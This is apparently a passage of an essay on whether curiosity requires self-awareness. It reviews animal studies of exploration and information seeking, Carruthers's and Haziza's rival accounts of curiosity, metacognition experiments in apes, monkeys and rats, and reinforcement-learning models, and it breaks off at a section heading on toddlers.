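# Does Curiosity Require Self-Awareness? Exploration, Self-Models and the Evolution of the Self

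## Curiosity, self-awareness and three senses of "require"

Curiosity is a motivation to gain information that does not depend on an expected external payoff. Self-awareness is the capacity to represent oneself as oneself. Psychologists have studied curiosity in children, adults and many animals since the late nineteenth century, and computer scientists have more recently built machines that seek out what they cannot yet predict. Researchers in both fields disagree about how curiosity and self-awareness relate. To want to find something out, a creature apparently has to notice that it does not already know it, and this seems to be a thought about itself. If so, few species are curious, and a machine would need some representation of itself before it could be curious. If not, something simpler drives exploration in mice and octopuses, and self-awareness must have evolved for other reasons.

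A mouse in a familiar arena finds a new object near one corner. It comes within a few centimetres, retreats, and later returns. Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, modelled the behaviour of 26 mice in this situation. Every mouse began with cautious visits, keeping its nose nearer to the object than its tail. Twelve later made bolder visits, with the tail exposed, and then spent less time at the object. Five became bold and did not reduce their time there. The other nine stayed cautious throughout, although nothing bad ever happened to them.

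Such a mouse presumably has to register that the object is unfamiliar, and something must draw it closer and something must push it away again. It probably also has to allow for its own movement, since the object appears to grow whenever the mouse runs towards it. It is much less clear whether the mouse needs anything like the thought "I don't know what that is".

### What counts as curiosity

The mouse is certainly exploring. Exploration is behaviour that samples unfamiliar options or places, whether or not curiosity motivates it. In an experiment in *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling*, nine hungry mice spent more time at a new object than eight sated mice did, and exposed their tails to it for more of that time, though they did not approach it more often. Some apparent interest in an object may therefore be a search for food. The evidence from octopuses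 is clearer. Nagel (2023), in *Knowledge and surprise*, describes an experiment in which hungry octopuses touched clams more than sated ones did. Hungry and sated octopuses explored plastic toys equally keenly, so hunger, at least, does not explain their interest in the toys.

Motivation is intrinsic when the attraction is the activity itself or what it directly yields. In *Curiosity-driven exploration*, Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues count novelty and surprise among the intrinsic rewards, and reserve "extrinsic" for the gains and penalties an experimenter sets up. The best evidence for an intrinsic motive comes from animals that give something up for information they cannot use. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* notes that monkeys, pigeons and people all do this to learn early whether a reward is coming, even when they cannot change the outcome.

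Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, doubt that an observer can apply this definition. A monkey that works for a look at its surroundings may expect the view to be useful. Or selection may have favoured monkeys that seek information in most contexts, because information is usually useful. They therefore define curiosity more loosely, as "a drive state for information", which leaves the motive open. Their first worry is a difficulty for experimenters. The second seems less serious, because a behaviour can bring benefits over generations without the individual animal expecting any, and only the animal's expectation matters to the definition. The narrower definition also picks out the puzzling cases, because behaviour explained by an expected meal needs no further motive.

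In 1954 the psychologist Daniel Berlyne separated perceptual curiosity, which draws an animal towards novel stimuli and fades as they become familiar, from epistemic curiosity, which aims at acquiring knowledge and which he thought applied mainly to humans. He also separated specific curiosity, as when a monkey works at one mechanical puzzle, from diversive curiosity, as when a rat with nothing to do wanders into an unfamiliar stretch of maze. Modirshanechi and colleagues find the line between perceptual and epistemic curiosity blurry, because perceptual curiosity leaves lasting memories, which might count as knowledge, and animals other than humans acquire knowledge too. This makes it hard to say simply that epistemic curiosity requires self-awareness and perceptual curiosity does not. Usage has also changed. Metcalfe, Schwartz and Eich (2020), in *Epistemic curiosity and the region of proximal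 learning*, classify a hungry mouse's search for food as perceptual curiosity, although on the definition given above it is not curiosity at all.

The other idea is the "information gap". Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, interprets curiosity as "cognitively induced deprivation", which arises when someone perceives a gap in their knowledge or understanding. As with hunger, a small taste increases the appetite for information, and enough of it satisfies the appetite. Theorists dispute whether perceiving the gap means representing one's own knowledge, but the wording at least suggests that it does.

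### Four grades of representing oneself

Much of what an animal registers about itself falls short of self-awareness. A woman in a shop glances at the security monitor and sees a customer whose bag is hanging open, then realises that she is the customer. She was representing herself from the start, but she represented herself as herself only after she realised this. A self-model is less demanding than self-awareness. It is any internal structure that carries information about the system's own body, actions, knowledge or errors and guides what the system does. The table sets out four grades, from least to most demanding, and what each would amount to in the mouse.

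| Grade | What the animal represents | In the mouse at the new object | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Own action | Which sensations its own movement caused | The object grew larger because the mouse ran at it | Self-model |
| 2. Own uncertainty | How reliable its perception, memory or prediction is | A signal that its guess about the object is poor | Self-model |
| 3. Own mind | Its mental states, as mental states | "I don't know what that is" | Self-awareness |
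| 4. Own life | Itself as one individual with a past and a future | "A thing like that hurt me last week, and I may meet it again" | Self-awareness |

Tracking one's own actions depends on a well-understood mechanism. When a nervous system sends a command to the muscles, it can also send a copy of that command, called an efference copy, to its sensory areas, which use it to predict the movement's sensory effects. Subtracting this prediction from the actual sensory signal leaves the part caused by the outside world. Whitford and Ford (2026), in *A primer on corollary discharges*, prefer the broader term "corollary discharge" because these signals can start at many levels of the motor system and need not be literal copies.

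The term "efference copy" comes from the German researchers von Holst and Mittelstaedt. *A History of Corollary Discharge* recounts their experiment on flies. A fly turns to follow a moving scene, a reflex that keeps its view steady, yet the reflex does not interfere when the fly itself turns and the scene sweeps past its eyes. In 1950 they reported that when they rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees, which reversed the direction of the visual flow, the fly circled continuously once it started to move in either direction. If flies simply switched the reflex off during their own movements, rotating the head should have made no difference. The circling makes sense if the fly predicts the direction of the visual flow its movement will cause and subtracts that prediction from what it sees. With the head reversed, the prediction adds to the visual flow instead of cancelling it, so the fly keeps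 turning to correct a motion that it is producing itself.

People do something similar when they talk. Whitford and Ford describe experiments in which volunteers repeat the syllable "ah" while researchers record their brain activity. The auditory cortex responds less to the live sound than to a recording of it minutes later. When the researchers distort the live sound, this reduction mostly disappears. The brain's signal must therefore carry some detail about how the voice should sound, beyond the bare fact that the person is speaking. Crickets have a simpler mechanism, in which a single identified neuron dampens their hearing while they chirp, and it requires no concept of self.

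Tracking one's own uncertainty is a form of metacognition, the monitoring or control of one's own cognitive processes. Researchers cited in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, while rats sorted smells into categories. Firing rates varied with how uncertain each decision was, and recent rewards did not explain this relationship. Many researchers call this procedural metacognition because it works through signals or feelings, without concepts of knowing or believing. Others reserve the word "metacognition" for judgments about one's own mind. This disagreement does not affect the grading, because a signal that carries information about the animal's uncertainty and guides its choices still counts as a self-model.

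Toddlers of 20 months selectively turn to a caregiver for help when they cannot remember where a toy is, although they do not talk about mental states until their third year. This behaviour requires only that they track their uncertainty. A five-year-old who says "I forgot where it is" is also self-aware, because she attributes a mental state to herself as a mental state.

The most demanding grade of self-awareness is awareness of oneself as existing through past, present and future, which the psychologist Endel Tulving called autonoetic consciousness. A person exercises it when she recalls getting lost in Lisbon and pictures herself lost there again next spring, but she need not exercise it to know the name of the hospital where she was born. Mirror self-recognition, in which an animal uses a mirror to find and inspect a mark on its own body, is the best-known test of a sense of self, but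 researchers disagree about which grade it measures.

A system can have one grade without having the one below it. For example, diagnostic software that attaches a well-calibrated probability to each answer tracks its own uncertainty but has no movements to predict.

### Three claims in one sentence

"Curiosity requires self-awareness" can mean that self-awareness is part of what curiosity is, that no mechanism could produce curiosity without it, or that it had to evolve before curiosity could. Different evidence bears on each claim, and a writer who switches between them can make a weak case look strong.

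The claim about what curiosity is is an old one. Kidd and Hayden paraphrase William James's 1899 definition as the desire to understand what you know that you do not understand, which makes knowledge of one's own ignorance part of curiosity. Metcalfe and colleagues make a modern version of the claim about epistemic curiosity, which in their view "should only exist in animals capable of metacognitive reflection". They allow that other animals may still be curious, but only in a perceptual or exploratory way.

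To refute a claim of this sort, one needs a creature that is clearly curious and clearly lacks the relevant grade of self-representation. But a defender can always reclassify the creature's state as some lesser kind of curiosity. An experiment alone will not prevent this, but evidence that the supposedly lesser state functions like human curiosity might: animals give things up for it, learning satisfies it, and the same brain mechanisms support it. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* also offers an explanation of why people find the claim tempting. Hunger aims at nutrients in the sense that its function is to get them and getting them ends it, but a hungry animal need not represent nutrition as its goal. It may just want to eat the food in front of it. Curiosity could aim at knowledge in the same way, without the curious animal having any idea of knowing.

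The claim about mechanism is easier to refute, at least in principle, because it rules out every alternative, so one working counterexample would be enough. The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how little machinery exploration needs, but it leaves curiosity undecided because the information it gathers serves its search for food. The worm has 302 neurons. On a new patch, it searches locally for about 15 minutes, then abruptly makes long, directed movements elsewhere. Kidd and Hayden report that this strategy gains the worm information as well as food, and that a network of three neurons could plausibly carry it out. Machines make better test cases because their builders can inspect every part and choose what to reward. A curious machine with no self-model would refute the mechanism claim for all four grades, though it would not show how curiosity works in mice.

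The evolutionary claim is that the self-representation in question evolved before curiosity, which could be true even if curiosity could have evolved without it. Kidd and Hayden recommend keeping such matters separate by using the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen's four questions about any behaviour, which are what it is for, how it evolved, how it works and how it develops in the individual. Comparative evidence would refute the claim if it showed that a lineage's ancestors were curious before they had this self-representation. A curious species that lacks it today is suggestive but not decisive evidence, because its ancestors might have had the capacity and lost it.

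The plausibility of the evolutionary claim depends heavily on the grade of self-awareness. Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021), in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, propose that much early sensing responded to the consequences of the animal's own actions, since an animal that moves its whole body will almost inevitably affect its own senses. If they are right, some tracking of one's own action may well predate curiosity. But that order alone would not show that curiosity needed such tracking, since muscles are presumably older than curiosity too. It seems doubtful that the sense of having a past and a future even came before curiosity.

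### The vocabulary of learning machines

Much of the evidence on mechanism comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. Its main terms can be explained with the example of someone who has just moved to a new town and has to find lunch every day. She is the agent, and going into a particular café is an action. The reward is a single number for how good the lunch was. Her policy is the rule that determines what she does in each situation, such as going to the noodle bar when it rains and the bakery otherwise. Her world-model is the part of her that predicts what will happen in the town, including the results of her own actions, such as having to queue if she arrives after one o'clock. If she always went to the best café found so far, she might miss a better one, so one day in ten she picks a café at random, which is exploration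 without curiosity. If she also enjoys finding out what an unfamiliar café serves, however the food turns out, that enjoyment acts as an intrinsic reward. In a machine, an intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes from its own learning or predictions.

In these terms, an agent can learn a great deal without curiosity. Nagel's example is AlphaZero, a chess program that became very strong by being rewarded only for winning games.

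The same terms can describe the mouse. In Shen and Dayan's model, the agent can stay in a safe "nest", approach the object cautiously or approach it boldly. A bold approach earns more intrinsic reward for information, but the agent is more likely to die if a predator appears. The agent starts with an estimate of how quickly that danger grows during a visit, and lowers it after each visit without an attack. Agents soon stay longer if their initial estimate is low and easily revised. They keep making short, cautious visits, as the nine timid mice did, if the estimate is high and hard to change or if they give heavy weight to the worst outcomes.

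The modelled agent represents only a few things about itself, namely where it is, how it is approaching, how likely it is to be caught, and how firmly it holds its belief about the danger. This is a self-model on the definitions above, but no part of it represents knowing or not knowing as such. The model reproduces averaged patterns of visits, which does not show that a mouse's brain works this way. It does suggest that the pattern of approach and retreat alone is poor evidence that the mouse thinks about its own ignorance.

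## What a curious rat has to represent

*The development of spatial behaviour and the hippocampal neural representation of space* (Wills, Muessig and Cacucci, 2014) describes how rats begin to explore actively in their third week of life. In an earlier experiment, Wills and other colleagues put infant rats in an unfamiliar maze, and the pups ran up and down its corridors, sniffing into every corner. The philosopher Peter Carruthers uses this experiment in *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* to ask how much a theory of curiosity requires of an animal.

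As a pup explores, it builds a map of the maze in its hippocampus, a brain region that supports navigation and memory. The map consists of place cells, neurons that each fire when the animal is in a particular spot. *Place Cell Networks in Pre-weanling Rats Show Associative Memory Properties* (Muessig, Hauser and colleagues, 2016) shows that at 16 days old, when pups first explore, these cells already produce a new firing pattern in new surroundings and return to the old pattern in familiar ones. The pup's brain therefore treats new places differently from familiar ones from the start, but this doesn't mean the pup is aware that it doesn't know a place.

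Philosophers have given four accounts of what drives the pup. It might want to know what is in the maze, be in a state that amounts to asking a question, be acting on a feeling, or just have an urge to go and sniff. The accounts differ in how much the pup has to represent about itself.

### A desire to know

On the traditional account, curiosity is a desire to know. Haziza (2022), in *Curious to Know*, defends this account mainly by pointing to sentences that sound contradictory, such as "I'm curious why dogs bark, but I have no desire to know why" and "I know who won the game, but I'm curious who won." Someone who believes on good grounds that her lottery ticket lost can still be curious whether it did, which suggests that satisfying curiosity takes knowledge and not just justified belief.

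The simple account has counterexamples. A person who needs medicine wants to know whether the pharmacy is open, but she need not be curious about it. People also want to keep the knowledge they already have without being curious about it. The philosopher Jane Friedman adds the case of a box that will kill anyone who learns what is inside. Someone might be very curious about the box and still not want to know what is inside.

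Haziza answers by defining curiosity more narrowly, as a desire to *come* to know something for its own sake. This deals with the pharmacy example and the one about knowledge people already have. A stronger desire can also override curiosity, as it can override a dieter's desire for chocolate. The person with the box wants to know what is inside, but she wants to stay alive more.

On this account the pup wants, for its own sake, to come to know what is down the corridor. The evidence from language cannot establish that by itself, because it comes from people who can talk about their curiosity. Carruthers objects that ordinary descriptions of curiosity may not match what it really is. This seems right, since everyday talk about hunger would not tell anyone how hunger works in a goat.

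### The argument from animals

In *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity* (2024), Carruthers presents a dilemma for anyone who defines curiosity as a motivation to know or learn. Either it becomes hard to see how cats and rats could be curious, let alone birds and bees, or these animals must have a capacity for self-awareness for which there is no good evidence. The argument can be set out in steps:

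1. A creature that desires to know something must represent its own knowledge, or its lack of it.
2. Rats, pigeons, monkeys and perhaps bees are curious.
3. At least some of these curious animals cannot represent their own knowledge.
4. So some animals are curious without desiring to know anything, and curiosity is not a desire to know.

The obvious objection to the second step is that these animals explore but are not curious. *Epistemic Curiosity in Kea Parrots and Human Children* makes a weaker claim, classing the exploration of a new place as perceptual rather than epistemic curiosity. A sceptic could go further and say that the rat is only looking for food.

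Some old experiments make the food explanation hard to believe. Nagel (2023) notes in *Natural curiosity* that rats explore a maze even when they have just eaten. Rats that were returned to their cages after 24 hours without food explored their fresh bedding before turning to food in plain view. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty crossed a painfully electrified floor to reach new areas. Rats that had never eaten outside their cages still explored mazes systematically, tending to go right at a fork if they had last gone left. This preference was no longer strong when both branches led quickly to the same spot, so the rats were apparently looking for a new place and not just a different turn. These results show that rats have a motive for exploring that is separate from hunger and thirst, but not that they represent their own ignorance.

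A different kind of experiment tests whether animals want information that they cannot use. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design. An animal chooses between two options, waits perhaps ten seconds, and then gets either food or nothing. If it picks the informative option, a signal immediately shows which outcome is coming. If it picks the other, the signal is unrelated to the outcome. Either way, the animal cannot change what it gets. Pigeons and starlings prefer the informative option even when it yields one-fifth as much food on average. Rats prefer it too, but they stop choosing it when they would lose a lot of food by doing so.

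*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* describes the best-known work on monkeys, in which Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka let macaques choose between three targets, each of which led to a small or a large reward. A cue revealed which reward was coming every time after the first target, half the time after the second, and never after the third. The monkeys strongly preferred the first target to the second, and they preferred the second to the third. The researchers also recorded neurons in the lateral habenula, a small region deep in the brain. These neurons responded differently to the same revealing cue depending on whether the monkey had chosen the target that always gave information or the one that gave it half the time. The researchers concluded that the neurons signal whether the monkey has received more or less information than it expected,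 as well as more or less reward. Nagel reports that in later work, macaques gave up juice to learn the results of gambles when the knowledge was useless to them, and gave up more juice the closer the odds were to even.

Pigeons might make these choices without any interest in information itself. A pigeon may simply come to like the signal that goes with food and mostly ignore the signal that goes with no food. This fits the finding that pigeons do not seem to seek out signals when only the bad outcome has a clear one.

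Monkeys might instead be savouring the reward in advance. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* describes a proposal by Iigaya and colleagues in which the surprise of hearing the news intensifies the pleasure of waiting for a win. Monkeys would then find even odds attractive for a reason that has little to do with curiosity. If good news has probability *p*, its surprise is roughly 1 − *p*, so the average boost is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. However, savouring does not explain why macaques also seek information about what would have happened if things had gone differently, since they cannot savour a reward that is not coming.

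A third reading comes from foraging theory. In the wild, an animal can nearly always use information about coming food, for example by leaving when there won't be any. The preference may have evolved for that reason and persist in the laboratory, where the information is useless. Ajuwon and colleagues take this to imply that the preference need not reflect curiosity. This objection seems weaker than the other two because the individual bird need not expect the benefit, as with Kidd and Hayden's similar worry about monkeys.

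Ajuwon and colleagues conclude that the most convincing evidence of human-like curiosity comes from the rhesus macaque. The evidence from rats is fairly good, since rats chose the informative option even when no salient signal announced that food was coming. Goldfish learned how the task worked but showed no preference for the informative option. Nobody has tried the task on an invertebrate, so the case for curiosity in bees rests on other behaviour. Bees make exploratory flights around the hive before they start foraging, from which they seem to form a crude map, and bumblebees learn to solve puzzle boxes by watching other bees. Carruthers admits there is no evidence that the mechanisms behind these behaviours resemble those in mammals. The flights might just be a fixed stage in a bee's life.

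This is a problem for the whole argument, which needs a species that is clearly curious and clearly unable to represent its own knowledge. Macaques are the most likely to be curious, but researchers disagree about whether they can monitor their own uncertainty and what that ability would show. Bees are the most likely to lack any representation of their own knowledge, but the evidence that they are curious is the weakest. The rat is probably the best compromise.

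Haziza also suspects a double standard. People say that a cat is curious, but they also say that it wants to look out of the window, and wanting to look is a desire about one's own perceptual state. If a cat's behaviour is enough to show that it is curious, it should be enough to show that it wants to know. Replying that the cat lacks the concepts needed for wanting to know assumes that curiosity takes fewer concepts, which is what the two sides disagree about. The experiments with monkeys help Carruthers a little, because they give a reason for calling monkeys curious that does not depend on how people talk. But they do not settle the disagreement, since a monkey with a desire to know would presumably make the same choices.

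Haziza's main reply is to the remaining step, the first. Suppose an animal can reliably detect whether it knows something, and when it doesn't, it acts in ways that reliably produce that knowledge. Haziza sees no reason to deny that this animal can desire to know, whatever concepts it lacks. Nagel defends a similar view. Animals with no reflective understanding of knowledge can still be surprised. If surprise rewards them and they learn from what surprises them, their appetite for surprise amounts to a desire to gain knowledge.

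Haziza's test may be too permissive. A goat gets thirsty when its body detects that its blood is too concentrated, and it then drinks, which dilutes the blood. By this test, the goat could have a desire about the concentration of its blood, which is hard to believe. Haziza could answer that the goat's body detects the concentration but the goat itself does not. But then Haziza would also have to show that the pup itself, and not merely some circuit in its brain, detects its ignorance.

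### A question, and what sets it off

Dennis Whitcomb, Jane Friedman and Carruthers himself, in a 2018 paper, developed the second account partly to avoid this problem. They hold that the content of curiosity is a question. The pup's curiosity has the content "what is around here?" and moves it to act in ways that tend to produce an answer. The question is about the maze, so the pup doesn't need to represent anything about itself.

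Whitcomb still counts curiosity as a desire, one that only knowledge satisfies. Haziza argues that this version cannot distinguish between some desires. Ann may want to *know* what Bob is doing or to *see* what Bob is doing, and different things would satisfy each desire. If the content of both is just the question "what is Bob doing?", it doesn't distinguish them. This objection doesn't apply to Friedman and Carruthers, because they treat curiosity as a basic attitude of its own, not a desire.

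It is harder for the account to explain what triggers the questioning. Fear begins when an animal appraises something as dangerous, but curiosity seems to have to begin when an animal appraises itself as ignorant, which would require the self-representation that the account was supposed to avoid.

Carruthers first argued that ignorance can cause curiosity without the animal representing its ignorance. His argument relies on a standard model of how brains classify things. In this model, each possible classification has a group of neurons, called an accumulator, whose activity builds up as evidence comes in. The accumulators suppress one another, and the first to reach a threshold determines the classification. A lower threshold makes decisions faster but less reliable.

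In Carruthers's example, a female chimpanzee hears the alpha male make a fierce threat-grunt at an adolescent. One group of her neurons represents the alpha winning and another represents the adolescent winning. Because of what she has seen before, the first group quickly reaches the threshold, so she predicts that the alpha will win and loses interest. Later she hears the beta male threaten the alpha. This time the groups representing each male's victory inhibit each other, and neither reaches the threshold. Since the outcome affects how she should behave towards both males, her failure to predict it makes her look up and watch. Every group of neurons in this example represents something about the males rather than about her.

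An accumulator that has not reached its threshold may just need longer, so the brain would have to wait for some time limit before counting this as a failure, but curiosity often begins almost at once. Carruthers therefore came to prefer a version with an extra accumulator that signals ignorance. The extra accumulator gains activity while the others fail to recognise anything, and it competes with them. If it reaches its threshold first, the chimpanzee becomes curious.

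Carruthers models this on a task in which people see a string of letters and decide as fast as they can whether it is a word. Researchers have successfully modelled people's "no" responses with a separate accumulator that builds up as recognition fails. This makes the proposal credible, though it is not evidence that chimpanzees or rats have such an accumulator. Carruthers calls the signal "model-free" because it works without even the simplest model of the animal's own mind. In the maze, it would rise whenever the pup turned a corner and failed to recognise what it found.

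### Fading interest and competing fears

The questioning account does not easily explain why curiosity fades gradually. A pup's interest in a maze declines as it gets to know the maze bit by bit, but a simple question is either answered or not. If the pup's question were "what is around here?", the first dead end would answer it, and the pup should stop exploring.

A defender can reply that people often mean more by a question than its literal words. A visitor who asks at lunchtime what is nearby wants to hear about cafés and restaurants, not churches, and an answer to that intended question can be more or less complete. The pup's question would then have to be something like "what are the main landmarks here, in enough detail for me to find my way later?" That question can have a partial answer, but it seems a lot to attribute to a rat, and even more to a bee.

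The account also has to explain how curiosity competes with other motives. Someone who meets a bear may be both afraid of it and curious about what it will do. Many psychologists think that people and animals settle such conflicts on a single scale of valence, meaning how good or bad something seems. Fear makes the bear's approach seem bad, but it is much less clear how the question "what will the bear do?" could seem good or bad. A defender could say that the person anticipates how rewarding it would be to learn the answer. But then she is thinking ahead about her own learning, which again looks like a desire to know.

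In Carruthers's current theory, curiosity still involves an ignorance signal but no longer involves a question. On this "motoric" account, the signal directly activates tendencies to attend, approach, sniff or handle, and the animal acts on them unless something inhibits them. The brain predicts what these movements will be like and evaluates the predictions for effort and likely reward, so that sniffing around the next corner comes to seem attractive. The learning that follows is rewarding and reduces the ignorance signal, so the urge to explore weakens.

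All of these quantities come in degrees, which would explain why the pup's interest fades gradually. The account also handles fear, because the attraction of going closer can be weighed directly against the danger. Even bees weigh sweeter sugar solutions against unpleasant heat. In rats, curiosity seems to outweigh fear early on. Nagel cites the psychologist Willard Small, who observed in 1899 that it does so by three weeks of age.

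A theory built on urges to sniff also has to account for a child who asks why the sky is blue. Carruthers suggests that children learn to ask questions because asking is rewarded. An adult reading a story aloud might ask what the bear in it is going to do and suggest looking at the next page, which then satisfies the child's curiosity. The child learns that questions like this tend to come before finding something out. Children also hear adults say that they "want to know" what happens next, and can learn to express their own curiosity the same way. If Carruthers is right, adults could describe curiosity as a desire to know even though it began as something simpler.

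Nagel doubts that a reaction to unrecognised things can explain why curious animals actively look for them. The hungry rats didn't need to see anything odd in the fresh bedding before they dug through it. Similarly, a person's curiosity about a sealed envelope on a hall table grows from the first day to the third, though the envelope looks the same. Carruthers can probably explain this, since the contents are still unknown even when the outside is familiar, and rival guesses about them could keep the signal going. The bedding is harder for him to explain. He can say that exploring has an innate positive value, which his theory allows, but this does little to predict when a rat will choose exploring over a bowl of food.

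Goupil and Proust (2023) propose the remaining account in *Curiosity as a metacognitive feeling*. According to *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, they also start from nonconceptual signals, in this case of the animal's own need for information. These signals produce a distinctive feeling, which drives the behaviour. The nearest human comparison may be having a name on the tip of one's tongue, when a person senses something about the state of her memory before she has thought about it. The pup would feel its need for information without thinking "I don't know this place".

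Carruthers accepts the signals but thinks they could drive exploration directly, without the feeling. In his view, the feeling mainly helps to explain how people report their curiosity, and he doubts that such feelings are as widespread among animals as curiosity is. Watching the pup in the maze probably can't show whether he is right, because it would sniff the same corners either way.

### Is the signal already a self-model?

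The ignorance accumulator seems to count as a self-model, since it carries information about the pup's own knowledge and guides its exploration. Carruthers agrees that it represents ignorance and that this makes the onset of curiosity metacognitive, though he calls it "innocently" so. The signal represents the pup's ignorance without representing it *as* ignorance, much as the woman watching the shop's security monitor represented herself before she realised she was the person on the screen.

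The pup's ignorance signal falls as it explores, though the maze stays the same, so the signal is tracking a change in the pup. This is an important difference from a signal for "edible", which nobody would call a self-model, even though whether a berry is edible depends partly on the animal's digestion. Without this difference, one might worry that too many signals would count as self-models.

The signal may not track ignorance very well, though. Nagel points out that if curiosity is a response to the conflict between rival interpretations, a false belief could end the conflict as effectively as knowledge. A pup that confidently mistook the new maze for an old one would be ignorant but have no signal of it. The signal would then indicate whether the pup's brain has settled on an answer, and only indirectly whether the pup knows. This would still be a self-model, but a less impressive one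 than "signal of ignorance" suggests.

Carruthers's earlier version, in which the chimpanzee's ignorance affects what she does but no part of her brain has the function of carrying information about it, is a more difficult case. Some researchers likewise treat this kind of uncertainty as an estimate of how likely things are in the world, such as "the beta might well win", rather than of one's own state. If they are right, an animal could be curious without any self-model of its knowledge. Watching a chimpanzee look up would not reveal which version is true. The speed with which curiosity starts is weak evidence for a separate signal.

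Much of the dispute between Haziza and Carruthers is about how to describe such a signal. Haziza notes that Carruthers had accepted by 2018 that curious animals can monitor their own knowledge and respond appropriately when they lack it. Haziza thinks this is enough for a desire to know, but Carruthers disagrees because the animal doesn't represent knowing as such. They could agree about what every neuron in the pup does and still disagree about whether it wants to know what is around the corner. Neither thinks the pup needs the thought "I don't know this place" to be curious.

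## Do monkeys, infants and adults consult their own ignorance?

Watching a rat pup in a maze cannot show whether it registers its own ignorance, so psychologists have designed tasks in which an animal does better if it keeps track of what it knows. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reviews one in which an ape faces two tubes, one containing food. The ape may choose only one tube, but it can bend down and look inside first. The experimenter puts the food in the tube either in plain view or behind a screen. An ape that keeps track of what it knows should look mainly when the screen blocked its view.

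### Looking before choosing

The first apes to try this were three chimpanzees and three orangutans, with 128 trials each. They always chose the right tube when they had watched the experimenter hide the food. When they had not, they found it on 67% of trials if they could choose at once and on 81% if they had to wait five seconds. They looked more often when the screen had blocked their view. On those trials they were right 83% of the time after looking and 45% of the time without looking, which is about chance. Most of the two-and-a-half-year-olds who played a similar game also looked more when they had not seen the hiding.

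The apes differed a good deal. An orangutan called Chantek always chose after a single look, whatever he saw. Another orangutan and a chimpanzee usually looked again whether the first tube was empty or blocked, so some of the looking may have been habit.

These apes were looking for food, so they were not curious in the sense used here. The task is still relevant because Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, explain curiosity and the search for food in the same way. In their account, both begin with a question about the world, here "where is the food?", and the ape's ignorance triggers this question without the ape representing that ignorance. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* treats the looking as a sign that apes know when they do not know, but concedes that a simple search strategy could also produce it.

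Later experiments make the simplest strategies unlikely. Call (2010), in *Do apes know that they could be wrong*, gave the task to seven gorillas, eight chimpanzees, four bonobos and seven orangutans, and found that they checked more when the stakes were high. Subias and colleagues add that apes able to locate food by sound looked less after the experimenter shook the baited tube to make the food rattle. An ape that just searches until it sees food would have looked anyway. When looking took more effort, apes made fewer unnecessary looks but kept making the necessary ones. According to *Information seeking about tool properties in great apes*, they also search for tools, and search more when a tool is completely hidden than when part of it shows.

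Call's apes made more unnecessary checks when the food was better. This is evidence against the idea that an ape looks only because neither tube attracts it enough to make it reach, since better food should then make it grab sooner. But the apes may simply have enjoyed looking at the better food.

None of this rules out a question about the world, since an animal can find out where the food is by hearing a rattle as well as by looking. Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, thinks the account leaves something out, and asks whether a curious animal merely detects that it is ignorant or also monitors how uncertain it is against some threshold. Such monitoring would be procedural metacognition. An ape that checks a tube it has already seen someone fill, and does so more when more is at stake, seems to be responding to a degree of doubt. Carruthers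 and Williams could reply that the ape only weighs how bad a mistake would be, but it would still need some estimate of how likely a mistake is.

The results from monkeys are less consistent. Macaques look first when they need to, but capuchins have failed some versions of the task. Carruthers and Williams suggest that capuchins solve problems by trying everything quickly, while macaques are more cautious. This is plausible, especially as *Chimpanzees and children are curious about social interactions* lists capuchins among the species that seek information about hidden food. So failing this task, like passing it, is weak evidence about whether a species is capable of self-monitoring.

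### Declining a test

The psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues tested macaques on judgments such as which of two lines is longer. A right answer earned a reward, and a wrong one brought a dull "time out" before the next trial. The monkeys could also touch a symbol to skip straight to the next trial. Most macaques skipped more often as the judgments got harder. People given the same task behaved much like the monkeys and said they skipped trials because they felt uncertain.

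Carruthers and Williams doubt that these explanations reveal much, because people readily interpret their own behaviour after the event, and uncertainty can make them skip a trial without their being aware of it. Carruthers and Williams think both species are estimating risk. On a hard trial, neither answer seems likely to bring a reward and a time out seems unpleasant, so skipping is the most attractive option.

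Capuchins provide some support for this. In the original task, which offered two answers, they did not skip trials adaptively, and some researchers inferred that they lacked metacognition. But guessing between two answers works half the time, so it is not very risky. When experimenters offered six answers, which cut the success rate of guessing below 20%, capuchins began to skip the hard trials.

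Proust replies that the animals must combine the size of the risk with their own uncertainty. She describes an experiment in which monkeys collected tokens for correct answers and lost them all if they made a mistake. Before answering, a monkey could cash in its tokens, but it then had to take a time out and still face the hard question afterwards. The monkeys cashed in often when they were uncertain. Carruthers and Williams could accept nearly all of this, since estimating a risk involves weighing a possible loss by its likelihood. They would deny only that the monkey's estimate is about its own perception.

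After the rats in the smell-sorting experiment made a choice, they had to wait several seconds for a reward, and they could give up and start again. Their willingness to wait, a measure of their confidence, differed between correct choices and errors even when the mixture of smells was the same, so the difference must have come from how the rats had processed the smell. The activity of about a fifth of the neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex predicted whether the choice was correct. A signal like this is a self-model because it tracks the rat's own accuracy, even though it may well represent "food is probably coming", as a first-order theorist would expect.

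In 2001 Robert Hampton reported a similar test of memory. A monkey sees a picture, waits, and then has to pick the same picture out of a set, but it can decline the test. Hampton's monkeys declined more often after longer waits, when the picture was harder to remember, and he concluded that they knew when they remembered. Carruthers and Williams answer that the monkey only needs to have a memory and doesn't need to monitor it. The test looks promising if the monkey still has the picture in mind, and declining looks better if the picture has faded. They argue that having a memory just means acting differently with it than without it.

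This is a good objection to the original result, but two later findings reviewed by Subias and colleagues weaken it. Monkeys with an impaired dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, can behave as though they do not know something they do know. Indirect cues, such as how similar the pictures are to each other, can also mislead monkeys about their own performance, making them bet too confidently or too cautiously. If the memory alone determined the choice, a monkey with a good memory should take the test. Carruthers and Williams could reply that the monkey also uses other cues to estimate its chances, but then it is doing more than having a memory.

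### Toddlers who ask for help

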